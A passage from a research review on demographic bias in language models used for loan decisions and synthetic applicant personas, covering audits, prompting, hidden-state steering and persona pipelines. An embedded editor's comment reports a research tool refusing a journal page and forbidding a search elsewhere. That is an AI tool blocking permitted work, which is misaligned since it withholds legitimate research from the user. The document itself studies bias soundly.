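An instruction to comply with fair lending law was less effective. It cut the approval gap by about 70 percent and the interest gap by about 30 percent, but mainly by treating white applicants worse. Their approval rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, while that of Black applicants rose by only 1.9. Interest rates rose for both groups, by 18 basis points for white applicants and about 8 for Black applicants. A bank that tracked only the interest gap would have recorded an improvement even though Black applicants were paying more.

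Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions: make fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act ("soft"), use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood's population ("explicit"), and act as a fair lending examiner ("role"). The table gives the average gap in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama adapted for finance | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
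|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Soft | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Explicit | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The explicit instruction worked best overall, perhaps because it specified what information to ignore, but it left most of the gap in the finance model and slightly widened it in Qwen. Asking a model to act as an examiner made three of the four models worse.

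The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusal. Under the soft instruction, Qwen gave applicants in Black neighbourhoods in Illinois fewer reasons than the same applicants in white neighbourhoods. However, it chose "Other" for 68.1 percent of the applicants in Black neighbourhoods, compared with 41.7 percent in white neighbourhoods. Across all models, "Other" was significantly more common for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 combinations with no instruction, 35 with the soft instruction and 29 with the role instruction.

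Agarwal and colleagues conclude that anti-bias prompting increases this disparity, but in their detailed results the number fell to 15 with the explicit instruction. That instruction also made Llama 3.1 8B cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations, a difference it had not shown before.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because they used different models and prompts. Bowen and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, which is much more capable than the models Agarwal and colleagues used, and placed their instruction directly before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, which sets general rules for the conversation, and used a chat format that three of their models had not been trained on. They acknowledge that this may have weakened the instructions. A lender can't assume an instruction that works on one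 model will work on another.

Cook and Kazinnik warn that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it, but they did not test any instructions. Their remedy alters the model's internal calculations instead.

### Newer models that rate Black applicants higher

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin tested 18 models from 12 groups of developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Each model rated 32 imaginary applicants ten times each for a loan, a job interview and a flat, which produced 17,280 ratings. The applicants differed in sex, race, age, citizenship and education. In the loan task, they all wanted to borrow $10,000, had a credit score of 680 and had made no late payments in five years. The models rated each application from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve).

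Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants in the loan task (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.58). The difference was 1.14 points for the job and 1.62 for the flat. In the loan task, 14 of the 18 models favoured Black applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5, one of the other four, rated them lower than white applicants. Women scored 0.53 points higher than men, and people with a degree scored 1.54 points higher than those without.

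White men without degrees had the lowest average loan rating of the eight combinations of sex, race and education, at 75.87. Black women with degrees had the highest, 2.94 points above them. The separate effects of sex, race and education add up to 3.01 points, so they can explain the gap without an extra penalty for being a white man without a degree. Education accounts for about half of the difference.

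A difference of 0.94 points on a scale of 100 is small, and its practical effect depends on where a lender sets its cutoff for approval. With a cutoff of 60, the difference would probably change very few decisions, but with a cutoff of 77, close to the average rating, it could change many. The difference also can't be converted into credit score points, because every applicant had the same credit score.

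The large number of ratings makes the averages precise, but the loan task used only one financial record and one wording. Chupilkin did not test an instruction to avoid bias and did not establish what caused the differences.

### Why the results point in different directions

The age of the models can't fully explain why the studies disagree. The three studies that found mostly worse treatment used models from 2023 to 2025, and developers may since have trained newer ones so strongly against anti-Black bias that they slightly favour Black people. But Chupilkin also cites a 2023 audit by Tamkin and colleagues in which a model favoured people whom the prompt identified as non-white or non-male. And among the models that Bowen and colleagues tested, the gap was much larger for GPT-4 Turbo than for the older GPT-4.

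How the prompt conveys race probably matters too. A loan prompt that calls someone "Black" looks like a test of discrimination, and a newer model may have learned to respond carefully to such prompts. A proxy for race, such as a neighbourhood statistic, may not produce the same caution. In the older models, however, stated race generally had a larger effect against Black applicants than a proxy did. If this explanation is right, the effect of stating race must have reversed in newer models, while the effect of a proxy may not have. Chupilkin's prompts contain no proxies, so the results can't show whether the proxy effect also reversed.

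The studies also used different applicants. Chupilkin's had a clean payment record and received an average rating of 77, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used applicants whom lenders had rejected. Bowen and colleagues found that the penalty grew as applications got weaker. The same 18 models might therefore treat a Black applicant with a credit score of 560 and several late payments worse than a white applicant with the same record, even if they slightly favour Black applicants with good records.

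The form of the answer can also change the result, as with Mistral's opposite gaps in approval and interest. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results nearly as much as the applicants' demographics did.

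A yes-or-no answer doesn't show differences too small to change the decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* therefore also records how strongly a model favours approval, before examining how it represents race internally.

These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in almost every respect. A better test would use current models and vary one thing at a time. Each model would see the same applicants with race stated, or suggested by a name or neighbourhood, at credit scores from 500 to 800, and give a decision, an interest rate and a rating each time. If the newer models favoured Black applicants only when the prompt stated their race, training had probably taught them to respond to the label. If they also did so for names and neighbourhoods, and for applicants with poor credit, the change would extend beyond the label. Adding marital status would show whether a model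 treats a divorced applicant differently from a married one with the same payment record.

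## Associations that persist inside models with even-handed answers

Some of the models in the loan audits gave Black and white applicants nearly identical decisions. Such a model may not associate race with credit, or it may have an association that training has kept out of its answers. Auditors can't tell which from the decisions alone, but the difference could matter when somebody asks the same model to write Renee Walker's profile instead of judging her application.

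### What pretraining and post-training do

A model learns to continue text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. To do this well, it has to learn which things people mention together. These associations include facts about lending and prejudices about borrowers, and pretraining does nothing to separate them.

In post-training, developers train a model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or adjust it towards the answers people prefer (preference tuning). Both methods score only the model's output, so the training counts as successful if the model stops writing that divorced women are bad with money, even if the association remains inside the model.

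In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, GPT-2 medium, to avoid toxic language. The training bypassed what the model had learned in pretraining without removing it, and a simple change brought the toxic language back.

Something similar happens with gender. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, had three small open models continue sentences such as "My friend is an electrician." For each occupation, they subtracted the number of continuations about a man from the number about a woman and divided by the total. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.90 for electricians, meaning nearly all its continuations were about men. After fine-tuning on about 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias, it scored −0.17.

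Fine-tuning changed the model's internals much less than its output. Its representations of occupations such as nurse and electrician still differed along the direction that separates words like "woman" and "man", though somewhat less than before. When the researchers deleted that direction from the original model, the differences between occupations in its output almost disappeared, which suggests that the original model had been using the direction to produce them. Certain prompts could also bring the stereotypes back after fine-tuning.

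Fine-tuning greatly reduced the bias in short reading exercises for English learners, but not in bedtime stories about the same occupations. The result for stories is more worrying for anyone who generates profiles, because a free description of Renee is probably closer to a story than to a one-line continuation. A model could therefore pass a test on short sentences and still stereotype her.

### When post-training strengthens an association

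Post-training can also increase demographic effects. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models, including ten pairs of base models and their post-trained versions, judge generated job candidates in 177 American occupations. Their figures imply that the base models selected Black candidates about 2 percent more often than otherwise identical white candidates, and the post-trained versions about 10 percent more often. This fits the slight preference for Black applicants that Chupilkin found in newer models' loan ratings.

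Part of the increase occurred because post-training made the models more responsive to the profiles in general. The base models hardly responded to anything in them, including qualifications, so they chose almost at random and couldn't discriminate much. Post-training made every qualification count three to six times as much, and the effect of race grew roughly in line, by about fivefold.

The direction of the effect also depended on how complete the profile was. When a profile left out work experience, post-training added a penalty of about 5 percent for Black candidates. A model may therefore favour a Black candidate with a full record but treat one less favourably when it has to fill a gap. Many credit profiles have similar gaps, although nobody seems to have tested whether a missing payment history has the same effect.

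Post-trained models selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, and post-training had widened the gap. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully public training data. In its safety examples, text supporting the equal standing of disabled people was 40 percent less common than similar text about race. Comparing three groups in one dataset can't establish the cause. But if the shortage of such text does explain the gap, stereotypes about divorce or bad credit may also get little correction, since safety training probably covers them less than race.

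Post-training may also strengthen a model's biased word associations while making it less likely to endorse them when asked directly. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues asked the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words. The base model gave the biased answer 49.6 percent of the time and the post-trained version 8.1 percent. When asked to match "black" and "white" with such words, with no mention of race, the base model made biased matches 64.1 percent of the time and the post-trained version 91.4 percent.

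The researchers argue that the post-trained model treated "black" as a colour, so its safeguards on race did not apply. In a smaller version of Llama 3, they inserted internal activity from a prompt clearly about race, and biased matches fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Strengthening a model's internal representation of race can therefore reduce stereotyping.

Linking the colour black with guilt may be ordinary colour symbolism rather than a view about Black people, and the results with names support this interpretation. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model made the biased match 38.5 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that safeguards depend on recognising race than that post-training made Llama more racist.

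### Equal approvals with different internal states

The most detailed study of hidden associations in lending is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, judged the applications and could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

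By the usual standards of an audit, Gemma treats Black and white applicants alike. It approved 27.27 percent of the applicants with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. It was also equally confident about both groups at every level of credit score.

To see what happened before the decision, Tripathy and Buckmann looked at the model's hidden states. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 48 in Gemma, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last token's hidden state matters most here because it contains information from the whole application and the model uses it to produce the answer.

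For each layer l, they averaged the difference between the two hidden states in a pair:

μ(l) = (1/N) × Σ [hᵢ(Black, l) − hᵢ(white, l)]

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for pair i, and N is the number of pairs. This is the matched-pair measure M from earlier, applied to the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. The result, μ, is called a difference vector. If names made no systematic difference inside the model, μ would be close to zero in every layer.

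Its length was close to zero at first, grew to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, and then dropped to about 8 in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a signal about race and then suppresses it just before answering.

The word "amplifies" could mislead, since the difference vector seems to have grown mainly because all of the model's internal numbers did. The vector was about 1 percent of the size of a typical hidden state at layer 24, where the growth began, and still about 1 percent at layer 46, near its peak, so the signal persisted without becoming a larger part of what the model represents.

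### Steering a decision from inside

A difference between hidden states might have no effect on decisions. Gemma could register that DeShawn and Jake are different names, much as it registers different counties, and make no use of it. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann used activation steering, which means changing a model's hidden states while it processes a prompt:

h̃(l) = h(l) + d × α × μ(l)

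The original hidden state is h, and h̃ is the altered one. Setting d to +1 moves the state towards the average for Black names, and −1 moves it towards the average for white names. The number α controls the size of the shift and went up to 40.

As a toy example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and averages (5.1, 2.0) for Black names and (5.0, 2.2) for white names, so the difference μ is (0.1, −0.2). Steering an application with a state of (5.0, 2.2) towards the Black average at a strength of 10 adds 10μ, or (1, −2), which changes the state to (6.0, 0.2) without changing the application's text.

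The researchers steered Gemma on a random sample of 100 pairs. Gemma had originally approved 32 of the applicants with white names. When the researchers moved its activations for these applicants towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24, nearly all 32 approvals became refusals at the highest strength. The same steering in early or late layers had little effect.

The effect was also lopsided. Moving refused applicants with Black names towards the white average rarely produced an approval. One would expect this if the model associated Black names with refusal more strongly than it associated white names with approval.

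Two other open models also approved the two groups at similar rates and had internal differences that grew through the layers, which complicates that interpretation.

| Model | Whose decisions steering changed most | Where steering worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Applicants with white names | Middle layers |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Applicants with Black names | Later layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reliable changes | Nowhere, because the output became incoherent |

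The hidden signal affects decisions in at least two models, but the asymmetry in Qwen is the reverse of the one in Gemma. The signal therefore can't be described as a prejudice against Black applicants that all models share.

A steering strength of 40 adds 40 times the average difference between the two groups of names. That difference is about 1 percent of the size of a hidden state in the middle of Gemma, so the addition is roughly 40 percent of the state's size. Changing the name on a real application would not have that effect. The experiment shows that the signal can change a decision when it is enormously amplified, but not that it comes close to doing so in normal use.

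Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference vector from layer 46 and inserted it at layer 24, which turned every approval into a refusal at a strength (α) of only 10. They argue that the late signal is therefore meaningful and not just accumulated noise. But the late vector is much longer, so the same α changes the model's activations much more. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the extra effect comes from the late vector's direction.

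### What the placebo tests exclude

The main result depends on pairing names from different racial groups, and ordinary variation between names can't explain it. When the researchers paired two white names or two Black names, the difference vectors were much shorter and changed far fewer decisions.

These placebo tests leave two other explanations open. First, any large disturbance might make Gemma refuse. The placebo vectors were shorter than the real one, so they pushed the model less at the same strength, and the paper reports no test with a random vector as long as the real one. The lopsided results are some evidence against this explanation, since a general disturbance should affect approved applicants with Black names just as much. Second, names can also suggest class, age or religion, and a vector built from names would include those associations.

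Tripathy and Buckmann then used sparse autoencoders to investigate what the vector consists of. These programs break a hidden state down into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable idea. None of the features that differed most between the two groups was obviously related to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or these autoencoders may have been too coarse to isolate it. Either way, an auditor using them would have no obvious "race" feature to switch off.

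The study also does not establish how much of this pattern came from post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma approved every application regardless of risk, so its decisions don't provide a useful comparison. In further tests, deliberate attempts to undermine the model's equal treatment of the two groups sometimes succeeded.

### Personas that act on what the model won't state

A different task can also reveal hidden associations, without anyone touching the model's internals. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das compared GPT-4o's answers to direct questions with the decisions of personas it had written. They tested three attributes (gender, race and political ideology) in each of four situations, for a total of 12 combinations. In one situation, the persona had to decide whether to join a protest after an official warning to stay away.

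When GPT-4o was given a person's decision and asked directly which group that person most likely belonged to, it usually chose "unknown" and showed a significant bias in only one of the 12 combinations. When it was then told to write 100 personas for each group and decide on behalf of each one, the decisions differed significantly between groups in 11 combinations. In the protest situation, 99 of 100 Asian personas obeyed the warning, while none of the Black or Native American personas did.

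The comparison is imperfect because the direct test offered "unknown" as an answer, while the persona test required a choice between two actions. A model that had learned to pick "unknown" whenever a question mentions race would do very well on the direct test for that reason alone.

The prompt used to generate the personas matters even more. It also described the coming decision, for instance by asking how likely the person would be to evacuate in an emergency. When the researchers left out the decision, or used no persona text at all, the racial and gender gaps in evacuation disappeared. GPT-4o had apparently written the stereotype into the persona and then acted consistently with it. The same could happen with Renee's form, where a user who asks for a profile "for a credit decision" may get a description that already favours one outcome.

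The personas' decisions also depended on which attribute the prompt mentioned. About 73 percent evacuated when the prompt gave a gender and 74 percent when it gave a race, but only 39 percent did when it gave a political ideology. Everyone with a political ideology also has a race, so these rates can't all describe the same population, and the one attribute given seems to dominate the whole persona.

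Newer models still behave this way. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 20 personas per group and place them in everyday situations, such as booking childcare or reporting a problem. It collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In nearly half of these, every persona in at least one group made the same choice. Across 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal option, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for white, Black and Asian personas.

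The team searched for gaps and discarded situations without one, so the 506 cases can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. When they repeated 306 of the situations with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order more than 90 percent of the time. But those models received personas written by GPT-5.4. If the stereotypes were already in the text, the other models may only have been reading them correctly.

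### Whether reasoning helps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could lead them to correct a stereotype, or it could merely justify the answer they would have given anyway.

Researchers have mostly studied these associations with word association tests adapted from psychology. In one common version, the model assigns each word on a list to one of two groups. The score is the share of positive words assigned in line with the stereotype, plus the same share for negative words, minus 1. A model that follows the stereotype for 90 percent of the positive words and 70 percent of the negative ones scores 0.6, and a model that assigns words at random scores about 0.

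Results are mixed on whether reasoning reduces these biases. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this test and found that reasoning reduced some biases but not others. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias in the ten models tested. All ten showed biased associations, strongest for race and nearly as strong for socioeconomic status. Neither study asked a model to write a profile, so it is unknown whether reasoning would make Renee's invented fields less stereotyped.

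### Whether a hidden association matters if the outputs are equal

These associations arguably don't matter if the model's decisions are fair. Applicants are affected by a bank's decisions, not the hidden states behind them, and Gemma's decisions were equal. A loan officer may likewise know the stereotypes about divorced women and still judge each file fairly. A model also needs some knowledge of race and credit to explain the history of lending discrimination or to notice a biased sentence in a loan file. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that removing such information might make models worse at legitimate tasks, and the experiment with "black" and "white" suggests that it could even increase bias.

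Researchers can observe equal outputs only on the prompts they try. Gemma's result covers one short form with two possible answers. Bouchouchi and colleagues' model improved on short sentences but not on bedtime stories, and GPT-4o gave neutral answers to direct questions while its personas differed by race. Associations seem to predict behaviour to some extent. In Jia and colleagues' tests, stronger associations correlated with more discriminatory medical decisions, and *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar correlation for other decisions.

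The second answer is more convincing for generated profiles, because a profile gives a model many more ways to express an association than a yes or no does. But it justifies testing more kinds of output, not treating a hidden difference as harm in itself. The difference vectors in Gemma and Qwen did not predict whose decisions they would change, and they are even less informative about what either model would write. A researcher could settle part of the question with the same 1,500 pairs by removing the credit score from each application and asking Gemma to invent one. The hidden signal would look fairly harmless if the scores were also equal, but if they differed by race, the equal approvals would have given a bank false confidence.

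<!-- Note to the editor: the Nature Machine Intelligence study of reasoning models (Lee and Lai) is left out. The research tool refused the journal page and said not to seek the paper elsewhere, which may also cover the preprint supplied. If the preprint may be used, it belongs under "Whether reasoning helps". -->

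## Ways to reduce stereotyping in generated profiles

A bank that uses a language model to write profiles like Renee Walker's usually can't retrain the model or edit its hidden states, but it can choose which fields the model sees, set some values itself, write the instructions and check the output.

### Leaving fields out

One way to reduce stereotyping is to remove demographic details that the task doesn't require. In the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues, a stated race changed GPT-4 Turbo's decisions much more than a name or a city did, so deleting the race field should remove much of that effect. A model doesn't need race or marital status to summarise a real payment record. A persona may need both, because a bank can't use it to study what divorced Black women want from a credit card if those details are missing.

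Deleting blank demographic fields, such as ethnicity, from the profile form can also reduce stereotyping. Van der Linden and colleagues never mentioned race in their prompts, but their form had an ethnicity field, so the models filled it in.

A model may still guess the missing facts from others in the file. A first name can suggest race, child support payments on a bank statement suggest a separation, and a joint mortgage suggests a marriage. Replacing the name with a file number is easy, but removing the address is harder because a mortgage lender needs to know where the property is.

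A bank can keep audits possible by storing recorded or estimated race in a separate file, where the law allows, and matching that file to the profiles after the model has written them.

### Drawing the fields before the model writes

If a persona does need race or marital status, an ordinary program can pick the values and leave only the prose to the model. The simplest program draws each field separately from published totals. The table compares the result with an invented population of 1,000 adults.

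| | Real population | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, widowed | 1 | 20 |
| Under 30, not widowed | 199 | 180 |
| 30 or older, widowed | 99 | 80 |
| 30 or older, not widowed | 701 | 720 |
| Everyone under 30 | 200 | 200 |
| Everyone widowed | 100 | 100 |

Drawing age and marital status separately gets the totals for both right but produces 20 times too many young widowed people. The overall distance from the population, D, is only 0.038, so an auditor who reported only D could easily miss the problem.

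Deleting implausible profiles doesn't repair the set. If 100 of 1,000 profiles describe widowed people, 20 of them young, removing 19 of the young ones would lower the widowed share from 10 percent to 8.3 percent (81 of 981). Li and colleagues similarly note that using a model to filter out impossible combinations does not fully match the personas to the real population.

A joint draw takes age and marital status together, from a table that counts each combination. No public table covers every combination of a dozen fields, so developers connect smaller tables:

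P(age, sex, education, job) = P(age, sex) × P(education | age, sex) × P(job | age, sex, education)

This resembles the formula for a language model filling in a form, but the probabilities come from counts of real people. Developers call this a probabilistic graphical model. If they leave a field out of one of the factors, they assume that it makes no further difference there. If that assumption is wrong, the personas lose a real link between fields.

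### Personas based on census data

The chip company NVIDIA publishes large sets of personas made this way. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes the company's software, reports ten regional datasets, including an American one with a million records. In tests for that dataset, a language model used alone failed to reproduce the distribution of ages, or of education by place and sex, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

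NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) lists the fields of an extended version, including name, sex, age, marital status, education, occupation, city, ZIP code and a "finance persona" that describes how the person spends, saves and invests. It lists no field for race, income or credit score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) announces a public version with 6 million personas, counting several descriptions for each record.

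*Designing Nemotron-Personas* (Meyer and Corneil) describes a pipeline in which a program first draws five personality scores and a set of demographic facts, including a full name and location. A language model then uses these facts and scores to write the person's cultural background, skills, goals and hobbies. A second request to a model turns this material into nine descriptions, one of them about money.

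The model therefore still has to infer a person's heritage, mainly from the name. The instructions tell it to avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences. In the last step, it must convey heritage through practices and traditions and never mention it directly. That could encourage the same details that marked Black and Hispanic personas in earlier audits, such as gospel music and salsa, which a search for racial labels would not find. Meyer and Corneil report no test of these instructions.

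Having the program assign personality traits at random before the model writes the profile is a more promising safeguard. If someone has already been assigned a trait such as being organised or impulsive, the model should be less likely to base their spending habits on their name.

### Links that the census-based personas lose

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compared the Korean dataset with official figures and ran a smaller check on the American one. In the Korean data, age, sex and province closely matched the official figures, but several relationships between fields did not.

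| Link | Official figures | Generated personas |
|---|---|---|
| Women among Korean managers | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Women among Korean plant and machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Korean engineering graduates in plant and machine jobs | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Young Korean men on active military service | 26–29% | 1.1% |
| Women among US construction labourers | About 4% | About 50% |

Some of these comparisons are imperfect because the military figures cover slightly different ages and the figures for engineers come from a survey of recent graduates. But when Bae kept only personas of a similar age and education, the gap for engineers stayed the same.

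The documentation for the Korean dataset warns that it treats sex, income, education and field of study as independent influences on occupation, without interactions. For the American dataset, NVIDIA gives the example of assuming that occupation does not depend on ZIP code once education, age and sex are known. That assumption would not explain why half the construction labourers are women, so users can't rely on the listed assumptions to find every missing relationship between attributes.

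The size of the loss also depends on how an auditor codes job titles. The Korean personas kept 58 percent of the real association between sex and occupation under one coding and a little over 70 percent under another. Marital status by sex came within three percentage points of the official figures, but elsewhere in the same paper the share of unmarried people is 9.3 points too low, probably because that comparison uses a different official table.

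Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measured how much the choice of official figures matters. They compared the Korean personas with several population counts by sex, age group and province. Against the population register for April 2026, the distance D was 1.81 percentage points, which is also the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup defined by those three fields. They converted D into the size of a survey with the same margin of error:

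n = (0.98 / D)²

For a D of 1.81 points, n is about 2,900 people. When the same personas were compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals, D was only 0.56 points and n was about 30,600. Users can reduce such mismatches by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they first have to choose a population to match.

### Where the credit score comes from

Public census data contain no credit scores. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes another census-based pipeline, whose listed fields include annual income and capital gains but no credit score. If the user asks a language model to add one, the model will make it up, even though evidence matters more for this number than for any other in the profile.

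A user could instead draw each score from published figures for the person's race. This would preserve the racial gap, but it would treat marital status as unrelated to credit within each race, much as separate draws treated widowhood as unrelated to age. A lender could do better by using counts of its own customers by age, marital status and score band. *NeMo Data Designer* says that NVIDIA's open tool for building these models accepts private totals as well as public ones. The paper also warns that a pipeline using individual real records can leak private details through prompts or intermediate files.

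### Tag-First, a two-stage tool

*Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) presents a tool that generates profiles for testing other AI systems. The user writes a configuration file that lists the fields, their possible values and the probability of each value. For example, the file can give 80 percent of people one race and the rest a separate race for each parent. The program draws the values, which the paper calls tags, and a language model turns them into a description or a CV.

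The published examples give each profile field its own probabilities. One sample persona is a conservative, wealthy, 22-year-old Hispanic woman from Spain who works as a research assistant, lives in Africa and sails. Setting the probabilities separately is useful for testing whether a system treats groups alike, because race no longer predicts class or occupation, but it would be a poor way to simulate a population.

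Automatic checks run before and after each profile is written. In the first, a model looks for contradictory or highly improbable tags, and the program discards any persona that has them. This step could bring stereotypes back, because the program would discard a wealthy Black farmer if the model judged that combination improbable. The paper doesn't report how many personas were discarded or their demographics.

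After the description is written, a model checks whether it states or implies at least 90 percent of the tags. This check finds missing facts but not added ones. A claim that Renee has been "rebuilding her finances since the divorce" would pass because it mentions the divorce. For a real applicant, it matters more to trace each claim in the description back to a field in the file.

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues generated 1,000 personas that passed both checks and counted the adjectives. "Resilient" appeared 110 times for women and 45 times for men, "dynamic" 297 and 151 times, and "financial" 46 and 75 times. They call the differences marginal because each word's share of all the adjectives differs by at most about two percentage points. For someone reading the descriptions, it matters more that "resilient" was more than twice as common for women.

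Controlling the fields therefore doesn't control the wording. The study also didn't compare these personas with ones the same model wrote without tags, so it can't show how much the tool helped. Nor did it analyse adjectives by race.

### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy. In loan tasks, its effect ranged from closing a gap between demographic groups to widening it, depending on the model and the wording.

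*Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) introduced GlobalBias, a dataset of 400 first names, with ten male and ten female names for each of 20 ethnicities. Four models each wrote 1,200 character profiles for these names, with fields such as hobbies, job, religion and social class. The prompt asked the models to avoid clichés and stereotypes and to treat all names the same.

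The researchers then trained a simple program to guess a character's group from the profile.

| Model | Gender (2 groups) | Ethnicity (20 groups) | Both together (40 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.9% | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.3% | 30.6% | 18.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

Siddique and colleagues conclude that the models stereotype even when told not to. But a profile can reveal a person's group without stereotyping it. For example, height was the most useful clue when a program guessed gender from the profiles, and men are taller on average. Religion was the strongest clue to ethnicity, which is harder to defend if nearly everyone from one group gets the same religion. Removing social class from the profiles slightly improved the program's guesses, so class seems to have added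 little information.

The accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. Each model wrote three profiles per name, and the paper doesn't mention whether the split between training and test data kept each name's profiles together. If it didn't, the program could have recognised details that a model repeats for that name. More importantly, nobody ran the prompt without the instruction, so the experiment shows that differences between groups remained, but not whether the instruction reduced them.

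*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested whether rewording the prompt works better than adding a warning. Five open models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Some prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some gave the same facts in interview answers, and others gave only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

Both the interview format and the surnames reduced the number of marked words in all five models, as well as the differences between groups. When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions in another language, but with surnames or the interview format it wrote all of them in English.

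Using surnames to indicate race may reduce stereotyping partly because models don't always recognize the group. Some models took surnames associated with Black Americans to be French and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. Such a persona avoids the usual stereotypes about Black Americans only because it doesn't describe a Black American. The interview format states the group explicitly, so its benefit can't come from this mistake. It also brought the answers of the best model, OLMo 2 7B, slightly closer to real survey results, while surnames did not. The interview format is therefore the better first choice, though these models are now old and the study didn't cover requests for financial details.

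### Swapping one field and regenerating

No remedy has yet worked reliably enough to use without first testing it on the bank's own task. The following procedure needs no access to the model's internals.

1. Collect records that cover a range of ages, incomes and credit scores, including weak ones. These can be personas or, with permission, real files.
2. Make two versions of each record that differ in one field, such as "married" and "divorced". To test race, state it in one set and use a wide range of common names in another.
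3. Generate each version at least twice, in separate conversations and with the settings of the real system. Keep every reply, including refusals.
4. Calculate the matched-pair measure M from the averages for each record. Compare the spread, the jobs and the wording as well.
5. If the profiles represent a population, compare them with official figures too.
6. Change the prompt or the pipeline, and repeat the test on new records.

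Everything except the tested field has to stay the same. In the Indian audit, naming a district seemed to shrink the gender gap only because everyone in that set was 25. The official figures in step 5 also have to be reliable, which is why Van der Linden and colleagues used only occupations with at least 50,000 workers.

The number of records depends on how much the answers vary:

n = 7.85 × (τ² + 2σ² / r) / δ²

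Here r is the number of runs per version, σ is the standard deviation of the answers to one unchanged prompt, τ is the standard deviation of the swap's effect across records, and δ is the smallest gap that matters. The chance of detection and the significance level are the same as in the earlier formula.

Suppose the model invents credit scores, σ is 40 points, τ is 20, and the bank wants to detect a gap of 10.

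| Runs per version | Records needed | Profiles in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 566 |
| 2 | 157 | 628 |
| 5 | 82 | 820 |
| 20 | 44 | 1,760 |

Adding records is more useful than adding runs. Even with unlimited runs, the bank would need 32 records to know whether the effect holds beyond the people it tested. Two runs per version are a good compromise because they let the auditor see how much the answers vary when nothing changes. A pilot with about 20 records can provide rough values for σ and τ.

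Wording needs a different calculation, because a phrase is either present or absent:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a phrase about financial struggle appears in 10 percent of married people's descriptions and 20 percent of divorced people's, an auditor needs about 200 descriptions per version, each from a different record, to detect the difference reliably. Testing 20 phrases at once requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number to about 375.

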